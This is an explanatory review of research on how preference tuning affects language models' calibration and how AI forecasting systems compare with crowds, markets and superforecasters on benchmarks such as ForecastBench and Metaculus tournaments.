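The best-known result comes from OpenAI's release of GPT-4 in March 2023. On part of the MMLU exam, OpenAI compared the token probability GPT-4 gave each of the four options with how often that option was correct. The ECE was 0.007 before tuning and 0.074 after.

An ECE of 0.074 is roughly what complete certainty would produce, even though it looks small. If a model put 100% on one option every time and was right on 85% of questions, about GPT-4's accuracy on the full exam in English, its 100% forecasts would be off by 15 points and its 0% forecasts by 5. There would be three times as many 0% forecasts, so the ECE would be 0.075. The match is approximate because GPT-4's accuracy on the subset may have been different.

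Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had already seen the same thing at Anthropic. Their base models were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and versions tuned with RLHF looked very poorly calibrated. But a single correction largely repaired the tuned models on three different tests. The correction was to raise the temperature, a setting that controls how spread out the token probabilities are, to 2.5. For a yes-or-no question, a temperature of $T$ changes $p$ to $p'$ as follows:

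$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/T}$$

A temperature of 2.5 lowers a probability of 99% to 86% and one of 95% to 76%. This rescaling never changes the order of yes-or-no forecasts, so its success in improving calibration suggests that tuning had made the probabilities too extreme without destroying much of the information in them.

Kadavath and colleagues called this a quick experiment and warned that heavier tuning might do damage that adjusting the temperature could not fix. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) also found that RLHF generally worsened the calibration of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's token probabilities. Xie, Chen and colleagues argue in *Calibrating Language Models with Adaptive Temperature Scaling* (2024) that the size of the shift varies, and they got better results by predicting a separate temperature for each token.

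Those tests all used token probabilities. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) tested stated confidence instead. They asked two pairs of models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to answer common-sense questions and rate their confidence from 0 to 10. In each pair, one model had only supervised fine-tuning and the other also had preference tuning. The preference-tuned models gave mostly high ratings, while the others used more of the scale.

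To find out why, Leng and colleagues gave reward models two copies of each answer, one with a high confidence score (7 to 10) and one with a low score (0 to 3). The reward models consistently scored the high-confidence copy better, even when human raters had rejected the answer. The researchers then trained a reward model to favour high confidence only on good answers. On a set of school mathematics problems, Llama3-8B's ECE was 6.4 points lower after tuning with this reward model than after ordinary tuning. This is fairly strong evidence that the reward model causes some of the overconfidence.

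However, a reward model can favor plain answers over confidently worded ones. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a reward model from the OpenAssistant project gave an average score of 4.03 to plain answers, 0.82 to answers with emphatic wording and −1.86 to hedged ones. Training on these scores would push a model to drop its hedges, but not to add emphasis.

### Replications in 2025 and 2026

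The models in those early tests are obsolete, but the main result has held up on more recent ones. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested base and tuned versions of six open-weight models on MMLU. They ran the tuned versions both with a plain prompt and in the chat format people normally use. The first three columns of numbers are the ECE of the token probabilities.

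| Model | Base | Tuned, plain prompt | Tuned, chat format | Share of wrong answers, chat format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 | 0.309 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 | 0.207 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 | 0.270 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 | 0.168 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 | 0.419 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 | 0.255 |

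Average ECE rose from 0.062 to 0.193 with tuning and to 0.220 with the chat format added. The tuned Gemma models' ECE is very close to their share of wrong answers, which is what it would equal if they were 100% certain of every answer they chose. The paper describes an ECE over all four options, but values this high suggest that it counted only the chosen one, so they aren't comparable with OpenAI's. Accuracy rose by about 5 points, but the average Brier score worsened from 0.153 to 0.232.

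The researchers also asked each model for a percentage confidence in each of the four options in turn. The ECE of these stated percentages averaged 0.39 for the base models and 0.61 for the tuned models in chat format. Answering 100% every time would give an ECE of 0.75, because three of the four options are wrong. The base models' ECE was much lower, about 0.10, when the researchers asked whether an option was correct and used the token probability of "true". This is good support for Sune's argument, because the base models' stated percentages showed little of the calibration found in their token probabilities.

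Some of the overconfidence depends on who appears to have given the answer. Tuned models' stated confidence was 18 points higher on average when the answer appeared as their own reply than when the same answer appeared in the user's message.

These studies compare a base model with the finished product, which has usually had supervised fine-tuning as well as preference tuning, and sometimes other reinforcement learning. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) separates the methods better. It took a tuned Qwen3-4B, whose last stage of training had been reinforcement learning, and trained copies on the same data by supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and DPO. Supervised fine-tuning restored good calibration. Reinforcement learning narrowed the gap between confidence and accuracy only by raising accuracy. However, the training data covered the same tasks as the tests, which is the case where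 the proper-score argument is strongest.

Not every study finds damage. *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models* (2025) found that tuned Qwen3 models had a lower ECE than their base versions, at every size and with three ways of measuring confidence. This contradicts the Qwen3 results in the table. Different prompts or questions could explain the contradiction, since Kim and Kang changed token probabilities drastically just by changing the text before the answer. *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation* (2024) found much less damage to Llama 3.1 70B's calibration than earlier work had suggested, except on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. This is consistent with the table, where Llama 3.1 70B had the lowest ECE of the tuned models.

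Tuning, then, usually harms the calibration of token probabilities on exam questions, but the amount varies enormously between models.

### What is known about uncertain events

Exam questions have fixed answers that a model may have read. The closest comparison on outcomes that involve real uncertainty is *Evaluating language models as risk scores* (2024), which asked models to predict facts about people, such as their income, from other details in US census data. With multiple-choice prompts, tuned models often gave probabilities near 0 or 1 and were overconfident, as the exam results would suggest. The base models were also poorly calibrated, but they were underconfident, with probabilities bunched around 50%. Asking for a numerical probability instead improved calibration for the great majority of the tuned models and tasks, and made the difference between base and tuned models less clear.

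The base models' good calibration on exams did not carry over to predicting these outcomes, which is a serious problem for the idea that a base model would be a well-calibrated forecaster. The outcomes were not in the future, but the models couldn't recall them from memory.

Forecasting papers that mention a "base" model usually don't show whether preference tuning damages calibration, because "base" often means the model before the researchers' own training. In *LLMs Can Teach Themselves to Better Predict the Future* (2025), for example, the "base" versions are Phi-4 and a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1, both of which had already been tuned. Yuan and colleagues' results don't answer the question either, because their target came from crowd forecasts.

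### Did tuning keep the 2024 bots near 50%?

Metaculus ran a forecasting tournament for bots in 2024 and noticed that the bots stayed closer to 50% than its Pro forecasters, who were willing to go below 2% or above 90%. The pseudonymous writer Gwern suggested that this might be an example of "flattened logits" or lost calibration in tuned models. (Logits are the raw scores a model converts into token probabilities.) Gwern asked whether anyone had tried a base model, such as the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3. Metaculus had not yet seen a bot that used one, so the tournament couldn't test the idea. In the discussion of dynomight's post, Gwern had made a similar remark about GPT-4's forecasts, which were "humped at 60%" in an earlier tournament.

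This explanation seems to be backwards for token probabilities. Tuning generally pushes them toward 0 and 1, and in the census study it was the base models that bunched around 50%. Stated confidence also went up with tuning in Leng and colleagues' experiment, although their questions had known answers.

A model can be overconfident even if most of its forecasts are near 50%. The blogger dynomight gave GPT-4 the text of 5,000 questions from Manifold, a prediction market, and published a sample of 24 forecasts, of which 22 were between 30% and 70%. On the full set, GPT-4 was overconfident. Events it rated 20% likely happened 35–40% of the time, and those it rated 80% likely happened 60–75% of the time. These forecasts were about twice as far from 50% as they should have been. Some of the questions were about strangers' personal plans, which nobody could forecast well without inside knowledge.

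Weak research is a simpler explanation for the bots. A bot that finds no useful news about an event should stay near the base rate to be well calibrated, while a Pro who knows more can justify a forecast of 2%. Averaging is another possible explanation. A bot might query a model three times, get 50%, 70% and 90%, and submit the mean, 70%. Averaging can produce underconfidence when the separate forecasts draw on different information, but when they differ only by random error it mostly removes noise.

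The most defensible version of Gwern's hypothesis is that preference tuning trained the bots to be cautious. OpenAI acknowledged in 2023 that RLHF could make its models too cautious and likely to hedge excessively. A rater who sees a model give a candidate a 95% chance of winning an election may find the forecast reckless and prefer 60%, whatever the evidence. If so, tuning kept the bots' forecasts near 50% by training them to give probabilities that raters found acceptable.

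These explanations predict different things. If weak research was responsible, the same bot should give more extreme forecasts when it has better articles. If averaging was responsible, the individual forecasts should be more extreme than the submitted ones. If trained caution was responsible, a base model with the same articles should give more extreme forecasts, and the tuned model's 30% forecasts should come true less than 30% of the time.

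### How token and stated probabilities could go wrong in opposite directions

Preference tuning could make a model overconfident in its token probabilities and underconfident in its stated ones, because the reward depends on the text of the answer. If the answer is "Yes" or "No", tuning concentrates probability on the answer raters prefer, which produces a forecast near 0% or 100%. If the answer is a number, tuning concentrates probability on the number raters prefer. For example, a tuned model might assign a token probability of 0.97 to "60%", making it almost certain to state that cautious forecast.

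Raters probably prefer different levels of confidence for different subjects. A confident correct answer looks competent in a quiz, while a moderate probability may look more responsible on a disputed question about the future. This difference would reconcile Leng and colleagues' results with Gwern's suspicion, but there is no direct evidence that preference tuning makes stated forecasts of events more moderate.

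### The experiment that would settle it

A good test would use an open-weight model whose developer has released the base version, the version after supervised fine-tuning and the version after preference tuning. Each version would forecast the same yes-or-no questions before they resolve, with the same news articles and no market price. A base model needs a few worked examples of the format in its prompt, so the tuned versions should get the same examples, first as plain text and then in chat format. Otherwise the test might only measure how well the base model follows the task.

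The researchers would need to report calibration error and discrimination for both stated probabilities and token probabilities read before any reasoning, because tuning may well improve one measure and damage the other. A few hundred independent questions should be enough to detect a rise in ECE of about 0.16, the average rise on MMLU. Detecting a change of 0.02 or 0.03 would take several thousand.

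They should also fit a temperature on one half of the questions and apply it to the other half. If the tuned model's token probabilities are then as well calibrated as the base model's, tuning has only made them more extreme in a uniform way, as Kadavath and colleagues found on exams. If they aren't, tuning has changed the forecasts in a less regular way.

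## Do models forecast as well as human crowds and markets?

Language models were far less accurate than human crowds in 2023 but had come much closer by 2025. There is little evidence that any of them forecasts better than a market price. Nearly all of these comparisons use the Brier score, so they provide little information about calibration.

### Why crowds and prices are hard to beat

A crowd's forecast is better than most of the forecasts that go into it because individual errors partly cancel. If $n$ people give probabilities $p_i$ with mean $\bar p$, and the outcome is $y$, then

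$$(\bar p-y)^2=\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-y)^2-\frac{1}{n}\sum_i(p_i-\bar p)^2$$

When a crowd's forecast is the mean of its members' forecasts, its squared error equals the members' average squared error minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose three people give an event 40%, 60% and 80%, and it happens. Their squared errors average 0.187, while the mean forecast of 60% has a squared error of 0.16. The difference of 0.027 is the variance, and it would be the same if the event had not happened. When people all make the same mistake, their forecasts vary little, so averaging barely reduces the error.

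The formula guarantees only that a crowd beats its average member, but crowds often beat their best members too. *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models* (Halawi, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an analysis in which the whole Metaculus crowd consistently did better than groups of its top 5, 10 or 30 forecasters. Metaculus uses the median, which works much like the mean but is less sensitive to outliers.

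A market pools opinions through trading. Someone who thinks a price is too low can profit by buying, which pushes the price up, so traders with better information have a reason to correct it.

### Accuracy against crowds, 2023 to 2025

Schoenegger and Park (2023), in *Large Language Model Prediction Capabilities*, entered GPT-4 in a three-month Metaculus tournament. The tournament had 843 participants, but only 23 of its questions were yes-or-no, and the typical question had 37 human forecasters when GPT-4 answered. GPT-4 couldn't update its forecasts as people did, so the researchers compared each one with the crowd median at the end of the day GPT-4 made it. The crowd had a Brier score of 0.07 and GPT-4 had 0.20, a statistically significant difference. GPT-4 was not significantly better than forecasting 50% on every question.

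One handicap was a lack of recent information. Halawi and colleagues built a system that searches for news, summarizes the most relevant articles and gives the summaries to GPT-4, which writes arguments for both sides before forecasting. The system averages six forecasts, three of them from a version of GPT-4 that the team trained further. On 914 questions from five platforms, it scored 0.179, compared with 0.208 for the best model without search and 0.149 for the crowd. The system and the crowd scored almost the same when the crowd's forecast was between 30% and 70%, so the gap came from questions on which the crowd was more certain. The test used past questions and limited searches by date, but leaked outcomes may still have helped the system a little.

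In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Schoenegger, Tuminauskaite and colleagues (2024) asked twelve models to forecast 31 Metaculus questions within 48 hours of each question opening. The models' median forecast scored 0.20, against 0.19 for the median of a tournament crowd of 925 people. The paper's title describes this as rivalling human accuracy, but the standard error of the difference is about 0.04, so the models' true score could easily be 0.07 better or 0.09 worse than the crowd's. The researchers' equivalence test rules out only differences above 0.081, which is more than the 0.06 by which the human crowd beat a constant 50% forecast.

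Lu (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters*, used many more questions, 464 from Metaculus in the second half of 2024, and gave twelve models news summaries for each. OpenAI's o3 did best, scoring 0.135 on the 334 earlier questions and 0.138 on the 130 later ones. Lu collected the news for the later questions on the day each one opened, so leaks from later articles can't explain o3's score on them. Because the study has no crowd score for its own questions, Lu uses the 0.149 from Halawi and colleagues and writes that models only "ostensibly" surpass the crowd. o3 did worse than the human score of 0.121 that Lu cites from ForecastBench, a continually updated forecasting benchmark.

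| Study | Questions | Models' Brier score | Crowd's Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schoenegger and Park | 23 | 0.20 | 0.07 |
| Halawi and colleagues | 914 | 0.179 | 0.149 |
| Schoenegger and colleagues | 31 | 0.20 | 0.19 |
| Lu | 334 | 0.135 | not measured |

The last column shows why a crowd score from one study shouldn't be used as the benchmark in another. The first and third studies used Metaculus tournaments only a few months apart, yet the crowd's score rose from 0.07 to 0.19, while the score for GPT-4 on its own fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Differences between question sets can be much larger than the differences between forecasters that these studies were designed to measure.

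Lu's comparison with experts is also flawed because it sets a median against a mean. The paper concludes that forecasters paid by Metaculus were far ahead of o3, but it compares their median score of 0.0225 across 157 questions with o3's mean of 0.135. The experts' mean was 0.157, which is worse than o3's. This doesn't show that o3 was better, because the experts answered fewer than half of the questions.

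### Calibration in the same studies

Schoenegger and Park did not report calibration, and 23 questions would have been too few to measure it. Dynomight's much larger test that year found GPT-4 overconfident.

Halawi and colleagues plotted reliability diagrams for the models alone and for their full system. The models alone were poorly calibrated. The full system was well calibrated, with a curve close to the diagonal, but slightly underconfident. Events it gave probabilities near 0 happened less often than it forecast, and events it gave probabilities near 1 happened more often. The human crowd was also well calibrated. The only calibration numbers in the paper are an "RMS calibration error" of 0.42 for the system and 0.38 for the crowd. These can't be calibration errors in the usual sense, because probabilities that were off by 40 points would be far from the diagonal. They are probably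 overall forecast errors, since the square roots of the two Brier scores are 0.42 and 0.39.

The researchers credit the improvement to the extra training and to averaging. The training may have worked partly by teaching the model the crowd's level of confidence. To prevent overconfidence, they discarded training forecasts that differed from the crowd's forecast by more than 15 points and averaged each remaining one with the crowd's.

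In *Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd*, Murphy's calibration term was 0.041 for the median of the twelve models. For individual models it ranged from 0.027 for Falcon-180B to 0.212 for Cohere's Coral, with GPT-4 at 0.075. The researchers conclude that most of the models were badly calibrated, which may be true, but 31 questions are too few to establish it. A perfectly calibrated forecaster whose forecasts fell into six bins would get about 6 × 0.22 ÷ 31, or 0.04, by chance, which is about the same as the median's figure. Only Coral's figure is clearly too high to be explained by chance. There is no comparable figure for the human crowd.

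Lu's diagrams show overconfidence, mainly about events the models considered likely. GPT-4.1 was well calibrated up to about 70%, but events it rated as more likely than that happened much less often than it predicted. Qwen3-32B was almost certain of some events that happened only half the time. The prompt made a large difference. When Lu asked for a film script in which two famous forecasters discuss the outcome, both Claude Sonnet models became very underconfident, giving about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time.

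Of these four studies, only the one by Halawi and colleagues shows the calibration of models and a crowd on the same questions. Their system and the crowd were both well calibrated, so the difference in Brier score must have come mostly from discrimination.

### Do models lean toward "yes"?

The twelve models in the 31-question study gave an average probability of 57%, but only 14 of the 31 questions (45%) resolved Yes. Schoenegger and colleagues compare this to acquiescence bias, the tendency of survey respondents to agree with a statement regardless of its content. They also call the models overconfident, by which they mean that the probabilities were too high overall, not too extreme.

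The statistical evidence for this lean is weaker than the reported test suggests. The paper tests whether the average of 1,007 forecasts exceeds 50% and reports a test statistic of 86. That value matches a comparison with zero, whereas a comparison with 50% would give about 11. More importantly, the 1,007 forecasts cover only 31 events. If those events had an average chance of 57%, there would still be about a one-in-ten chance that 14 or fewer of them happened.

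A lean toward Yes is still plausible. Many forecasting questions ask whether something dramatic will happen by a deadline, such as whether Hamas would lose control of Gaza before 2024, and the answer is usually No. A model that takes the question itself as a sign that the event is likely will forecast too high. Prophet Arena's experiment with separate Yes and No questions also suggested a lean toward Yes, though not conclusively. But all five of the newer models in KalshiBench answered "yes" less often than the questions resolved Yes. Yes-or-no answers can't reveal a model's average probability, but these show no sign of a strong lean toward Yes.

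### What a copied price would score

In a second experiment, Schoenegger and colleagues told GPT-4 and Claude 2 the human crowd's median and let them revise their forecasts. GPT-4's Brier score improved from 0.17 to 0.14 and Claude's from 0.22 to 0.15. Averaging each model's original forecast with the crowd median would have done slightly better, at 0.13 and 0.14, so the improvement is not evidence that the models judged well when to trust the crowd.

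A model that repeats a market price gets the same Brier score and calibration as the price, without doing any forecasting. This matters for ForecastBench because half of its questions come from markets and forecasting platforms, and its prompts include the price from ten days before forecasts are due.

Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated what copying would score. For each market question, ForecastBench subtracts the squared error of the market price on the due date from the squared error of the forecast. Let $d$ be a forecaster's average difference and $C$ the average squared error of those prices, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The published score is

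$$\text{Index}=100\left(1-\sqrt{C+d}\right)$$

Higher scores are better, and always forecasting 50% scores 50. Copying the market price on the due date makes $d$ zero and scores 72.3. Participants were shown an older price, whose Brier score was 0.0076 worse, so copying that price scores 70.9. Of the 273 leaderboard entries, 204 scored 70.9 or lower.

ForecastBench also runs its own models on identical questions with and without the market price. Their median score was 51.5 without the price, barely better than always forecasting 50%. The median rose to 68.1 when the models were given the price, but they would have scored higher by repeating it.

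Dominus's headline result is less favorable to models. It reports that, of 527 entries with enough resolved questions, 442 were significantly worse than the price they were shown and none was significantly better. However, the test used the due-date price, while the prompt gave an older one. Even an exact copy of the older price would score worse on average than the due-date price, so some of the 442 may have matched or improved on the price they saw.

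An AI system called Cassi came closest to significantly beating the due-date price, with a squared error 0.022 lower. The difference is significant on its own ($p=0.004$) but not after correcting for 527 tests. Dominus argues that the uncorrected test is fair because the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, had already singled out Cassi. That argument is weak because the institute singled out Cassi for its high rank on the same leaderboard.

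### Testing for information beyond the price

A model can lose to the price and still know something that traders don't. To test for this, a statistician fits a regression that predicts outcomes from both the price $m$ and the forecast $f$:

$$\ln\frac{P(y=1)}{P(y=0)}=a+b\ln\frac{m}{1-m}+c\ln\frac{f}{1-f}$$

The statistician then refits the regression without the forecast and compares the two average log scores. If including the forecast barely improves the score, the forecast adds almost no information to the price. The test doesn't measure calibration, because the regression rescales both inputs and an overconfident model with useful information can still pass.

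The gain in log score is a more robust measure than the coefficient $c$, which is unstable when the forecast closely follows the price because the regression can't reliably separate their effects. The gain needs a correction, since an extra term always improves the fit to the data used for fitting. With $N$ questions, a forecast that adds no information to the price gains about $1/(2N)$ on average, which is 0.002 for 250 questions and 0.01 for 50.

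*Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (2026), a preprint from Vaticinus Research, a company that develops forecasting systems, applied this test to 370,972 ForecastBench forecasts from 25 rounds between July 2024 and May 2026. The models' average gain was 0.0046 before the correction and 0.0012 after it. For an event priced at 50%, a gain of 0.0012 is about what a forecaster would get from learning that the true chance is 52.4%. Newer models did no better than older ones.

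In the July 2024 round, 23 superforecasters had an average gain of about 0.09, equivalent to learning that an event priced at 50% has a true chance of 71%. The best of 130 model set-ups in that round was GPT-4o with the market price in its prompt. Its Brier score was 0.100, worse than the price's 0.069, and its forecasts added no information to the price.

The result for models is fairly convincing, because the sample is large and a check on questions held out from the fitting gave a gain of −0.001 for the first round. But the result mostly concerns models without search or other tools. Systems that outside teams submitted, some of which search the web, had an average gain of 0.004, nearly all of it from a single round. The company has some commercial interest in the conclusion that off-the-shelf models add nothing, although it used public data and says it has released its code.

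The human figure is much less certain. It comes from 56 questions, and each person answered about half of them. The 95% confidence interval for the gap between people and models on those questions runs from 0.004 to 0.177. The superforecasters may also have had newer information than the price reflected. Vaticinus Research reports a Brier score of 0.131 for the price on these questions, while Dominus reports 0.100 for the due-date price on almost the same set. Vaticinus Research therefore probably used the older price, and up to ten days of extra news could account for part of the human advantage.

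### Evidence that models add something

Other studies have found that models improve on prices in combination with them. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, show how this can happen even if the model is the worse forecaster. Let $g$ be the price and $f$ the model's forecast. The best combined forecast moves the price a fraction $\lambda$ of the way toward the model's forecast, where

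$$\lambda=\frac{E[(f-g)(y-g)]}{E[(f-g)^2]}$$

The numerator is positive if the model's forecast tends to be above the price when the price is too low and below it when the price is too high. Suppose the price is 70% on many questions. The model's forecast is 80% on half of them, and 72% of those events happen. Its forecast is 60% on the other half, and 68% of those happen. The model is off by 8 points and the price by 2, but moving the price one fifth of the way toward the model's forecast gives the correct probabilities, 72% and 68%.

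Tiwari and colleagues tested four open-weight models, without search, on 4,974 resolved questions. Each question also had an outside forecast, which the models were not shown: a market price for 2,941 questions, a crowd forecast for 1,513 and a statistical model's forecast for 520. The best model alone had a Brier score 25% worse than that of the recalibrated outside forecasts. Combining the models with those forecasts improved the forecasts' score by 3.35% (95% confidence interval 1.8% to 4.9%), from 0.0757 to about 0.0732. The models made larger corrections in markets with few participants. When a model saw the outside forecast before answering, the improvement from combining the two fell by about half.

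This improvement is small, so the study conflicts with the Vaticinus preprint less than their headline findings suggest. The improvement also comes from a backtest in which each model's stated cutoff could be as little as 31 days before the forecast date. If a few outcomes had leaked into the training data, their effect would look the same as that of information not reflected in the market price.

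A system that does its own research is more likely to find information that traders don't have. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from the investment firm Bridgewater in which several agents search the news independently and a supervisor agent runs further searches to resolve their disagreements. On 1,610 questions from liquid markets, the system was slightly less accurate than the price, but combining the two was more accurate than using the price alone. This was also a backtest, though the team checked for leaked information and found the system competitive with prices in a small live test. Halawi and colleagues had similarly improved the crowd's score from 0.149 to 0.146 by combining its forecasts with their system's, giving the system one fifth of the weight.

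*Forecasting Future Language* (2026) studies markets on what companies will say in their earnings calls, a setting that ought to suit language models. The model starts from the market price and revises it using relevant text. A cautious mix of the price and the revised forecast consistently outperformed the price alone.

Evidence that a model alone can beat market prices is weaker. GPT-5's narrow lead over the market in Prophet Arena could be due to chance, and its input included the market price.

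## Have models caught up with superforecasters and professionals?

By late 2026, the best AI forecasting systems were about as accurate as elite human forecasters on both public tests that compare them. On ForecastBench, that conclusion depends on a statistical adjustment, because its superforecasters and current AI systems have never answered the same questions. Metaculus gives its Pro forecasters and bots (automated forecasters that developers build around language models) the same live questions, but only about a hundred a season. It is much less clear how their calibration compares, because the only calibration curves that include both bots and Pros seem to be from 2024.

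### How ForecastBench compares people and models

ForecastBench releases 500 yes-or-no questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates and public data on things like share prices, inflation and armed conflict. One was whether the swimmer Summer McIntosh would still hold a particular world record a month later. The other half are market questions from Polymarket, Metaculus and two similar platforms. Some are about one-off events, such as whether hostilities between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties in the summer of 2025. The two kinds count equally toward a forecaster's overall score.

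The human forecasts come from a single round in July 2024. Dominus counts 39 superforecasters in that round, and 57 market questions and 521 dataset questions that had resolved by August 2026. The 57 market questions determine half of the superforecasters' score. AI systems have since answered new questions, which could be easier or harder. The Forecasting Research Institute corrects for this by estimating each question's difficulty and taking it into account when scoring the forecasts, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger described in *How well can large language models predict the future?* in October 2025.

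On market questions, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Dataset questions have no price, so the institute fits a model in which forecaster $i$ has a squared error on question $j$ of

$$s_{ij}=a_i+g_j+e_{ij}$$

Here $a_i$ is the forecaster's usual level of error, $g_j$ is the difficulty of the question and $e_{ij}$ is the remaining error. Suppose an older model had a Brier score 0.03 worse than the superforecasters' on the 2024 questions, and a new model scores 0.04 better than the older model on questions from 2025. The new model is then estimated to be 0.01 better than the superforecasters, although it answered none of their questions.

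This inference assumes the older model is equally good in both years. A model's knowledge goes out of date, so the older model probably does worse in 2025. That makes the 2025 questions look harder than they are and overstates the new model's skill. The institute limits the error by leaving models out of the difficulty estimate once they are more than a year past their training cutoff. But a comparison that spans two years then has to be made in several steps, and small errors in each can add up.

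Market questions don't have this problem, but comparing scores on them requires the price to be equally hard to beat on both sets. Dominus found that forecasters generally do better against the price when it is near 50% than when it is near 0% or 100%, so the mix of questions could matter. But reweighting for the superforecasters' mix changed their expected score by only 0.0006.

Since March 2026 the leaderboard has reported adjusted scores as a Brier Index, which is 100 times one minus the square root of the Brier score. The square root makes good forecasters look less impressive. An index of 68.9 is 38% of the way from 50 (always forecasting 50%) to 100 (perfect forecasts), but the corresponding Brier score of 0.097 is 61% of the way from 0.25 to zero.

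The index can also move when nobody has changed a forecast, because the institute adds the average difficulty of the whole pool back into the adjusted market score. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 to 75.6 because the pool had become harder, although their forecasts were two years old. Only scores taken on the same date are comparable.

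### From a clear human lead to a near tie

In October 2025 the best model on the leaderboard was GPT-4.5, with an adjusted Brier score of 0.101 against the superforecasters' 0.081. The public's median forecast had fallen to 22nd place from second a year earlier. GPT-4.5 mostly copied the market prices in its prompt, so some of the models' progress was less impressive than it looks. Bastani and colleagues extrapolated the trend and expected models to match superforecasters in November 2026, with a 95% interval from December 2025 to January 2028.

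Outside teams soon did better than the institute's own model runs. Early in 2026, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that two of these teams were tied for second place, 0.017 behind the superforecasters. xAI averaged eight forecasts from a preview of Grok 4.20 that had access to web search and a programming tool. The company Cassi used a longer process, in which models broke a question into parts, searched for recent news and forecast separately before another model combined their reasoning.

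In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecaster median. The null hypothesis was that the system and the superforecasters were equally accurate. The one-sided p-value was 0.41 for Cassi's system, 0.15 and 0.16 for two from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind.

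These results don't show that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters. If the estimates are roughly normally distributed, a p-value of 0.15 means the system was about one standard error behind. A 95% interval would run from three standard errors behind to nearly one ahead, so the superforecasters could still be clearly better. Cassi was about a quarter of a standard error behind, which is better evidence of a small gap.

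Cassi's system also ranked above the superforecasters on market questions, which no AI system had done before, but the lead could easily be due to chance. By Dominus's figures, Cassi's squared error was 0.022 lower than the market price's, and the superforecasters' was 0.017 lower on the questions they answered. The difference of 0.005 has a standard error of about 0.012, calculated from the published intervals.

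Focusing on the top system among the leaderboard's hundreds of entries also introduces selection bias. If twenty systems were equally good and their errors were independent, the luckiest would look almost two standard errors better than it was. The real effect is smaller because the systems answer many of the same questions, so their errors are correlated. Still, a p-value for one system doesn't account for how many others could have come first.

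Little had changed by the autumn. In *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, Harford (2026) gives an index of 68.9 for superforecasters, 68.8 for the best specialised AI systems, 62.8 for ordinary people and just over 61 for language models with no special tuning. The last two figures seem to contradict the finding that models passed the public in 2025. The results probably differ because the 2025 ranking included models with market prices in their prompts, while Harford's figure for ordinary models comes from a separate leaderboard where they don't get prices.

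### The dispute over the human baseline

Within days of the July announcement, Good Judgment, a company that sells forecasts by superforecasters, objected in *Not So Fast* that the institute was comparing improving AI systems with a fixed set of forecasts from 2024, made by people who worked largely alone and rarely updated. The company's superforecasters normally discuss questions in teams and revise their forecasts as news arrives. In an earlier article, *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, the company also said that the 2024 forecasters had to answer many questions under severe time limits. About eight people forecast each question, compared with at least 16 in even a basic commercial job.

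These are good reasons to think that superforecasters can do better than their ForecastBench score. They don't undermine the narrower claim that AI systems now match that score, and the AI systems are also limited to forecasting each market question once. The comparison also favors the superforecasters in one way. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post on the Effective Altruism Forum pointed out that the benchmark compares a single model with the median of a group, which is usually more accurate than most of its members. That was a fair objection to the GPT-4.5 comparison, but it applies less to Cassi and xAI, whose systems also combine several forecasts.

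Good Judgment's complaint about the questions is harder to answer. Dataset questions reward looking up long data series and calculating base rates, which is tedious for people and easy for a machine. Developers can also practise on the data sources, which are now public. The institute itself says that language models may have an advantage on these questions and treats market questions as the better test in some ways. But Good Judgment notes that some market questions can be answered in much the same way, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. A high score on ForecastBench is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast an unprecedented political crisis, for which there is no data series.

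The company also suspects that leading systems get their scores by copying market prices. Copying can't explain Cassi's result on market questions, because Cassi scored better than the prices themselves. The superforecasters also had the price, and one of them wrote that the market's 36% seemed about right.

Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions as evidence that people still have better judgment than AI. An AI system did only as well as the market, and its explanations showed that it relied on market prices. Before the September 2025 meeting, superforecasters gave a rate cut a 100% chance, while the market's figure was in the low 90s and the AI system's was for a time below 90%. The cut happened, but forecasting 100% instead of 92% improves the Brier score on that question by 0.006, and one correct forecast can't show that events superforecasters call certain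 always happen.

Early ForecastBench rankings warrant caution because some have reversed. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on its preliminary leaderboard, which counts only dataset questions. By mid-April, three of the four had fallen below them. In July, 17 systems ranked above the superforecasters on the same leaderboard. The institute expects many of them to stay there and says its tests found these early rankings fairly stable, but the earlier reversal suggests that some will drop back.

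The institute itself gives similar caveats. It says that its extrapolation from 2024 becomes less reliable over time, that results may change as more questions resolve, and that the overlapping intervals are more consistent with parity than with an AI lead.

One way to avoid the extrapolation is to give an AI system questions that superforecasters have already answered. Bridgewater's AIA Forecaster answered questions from two old ForecastBench rounds and scored 0.108, against 0.111 for the superforecasters. But this was a backtest, with the usual risk that outcomes had leaked to the system. In *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of its own and others' analyses, Metaculus calls it the most careful of the backtests reported to show parity, but doesn't accept any of them as conclusive.

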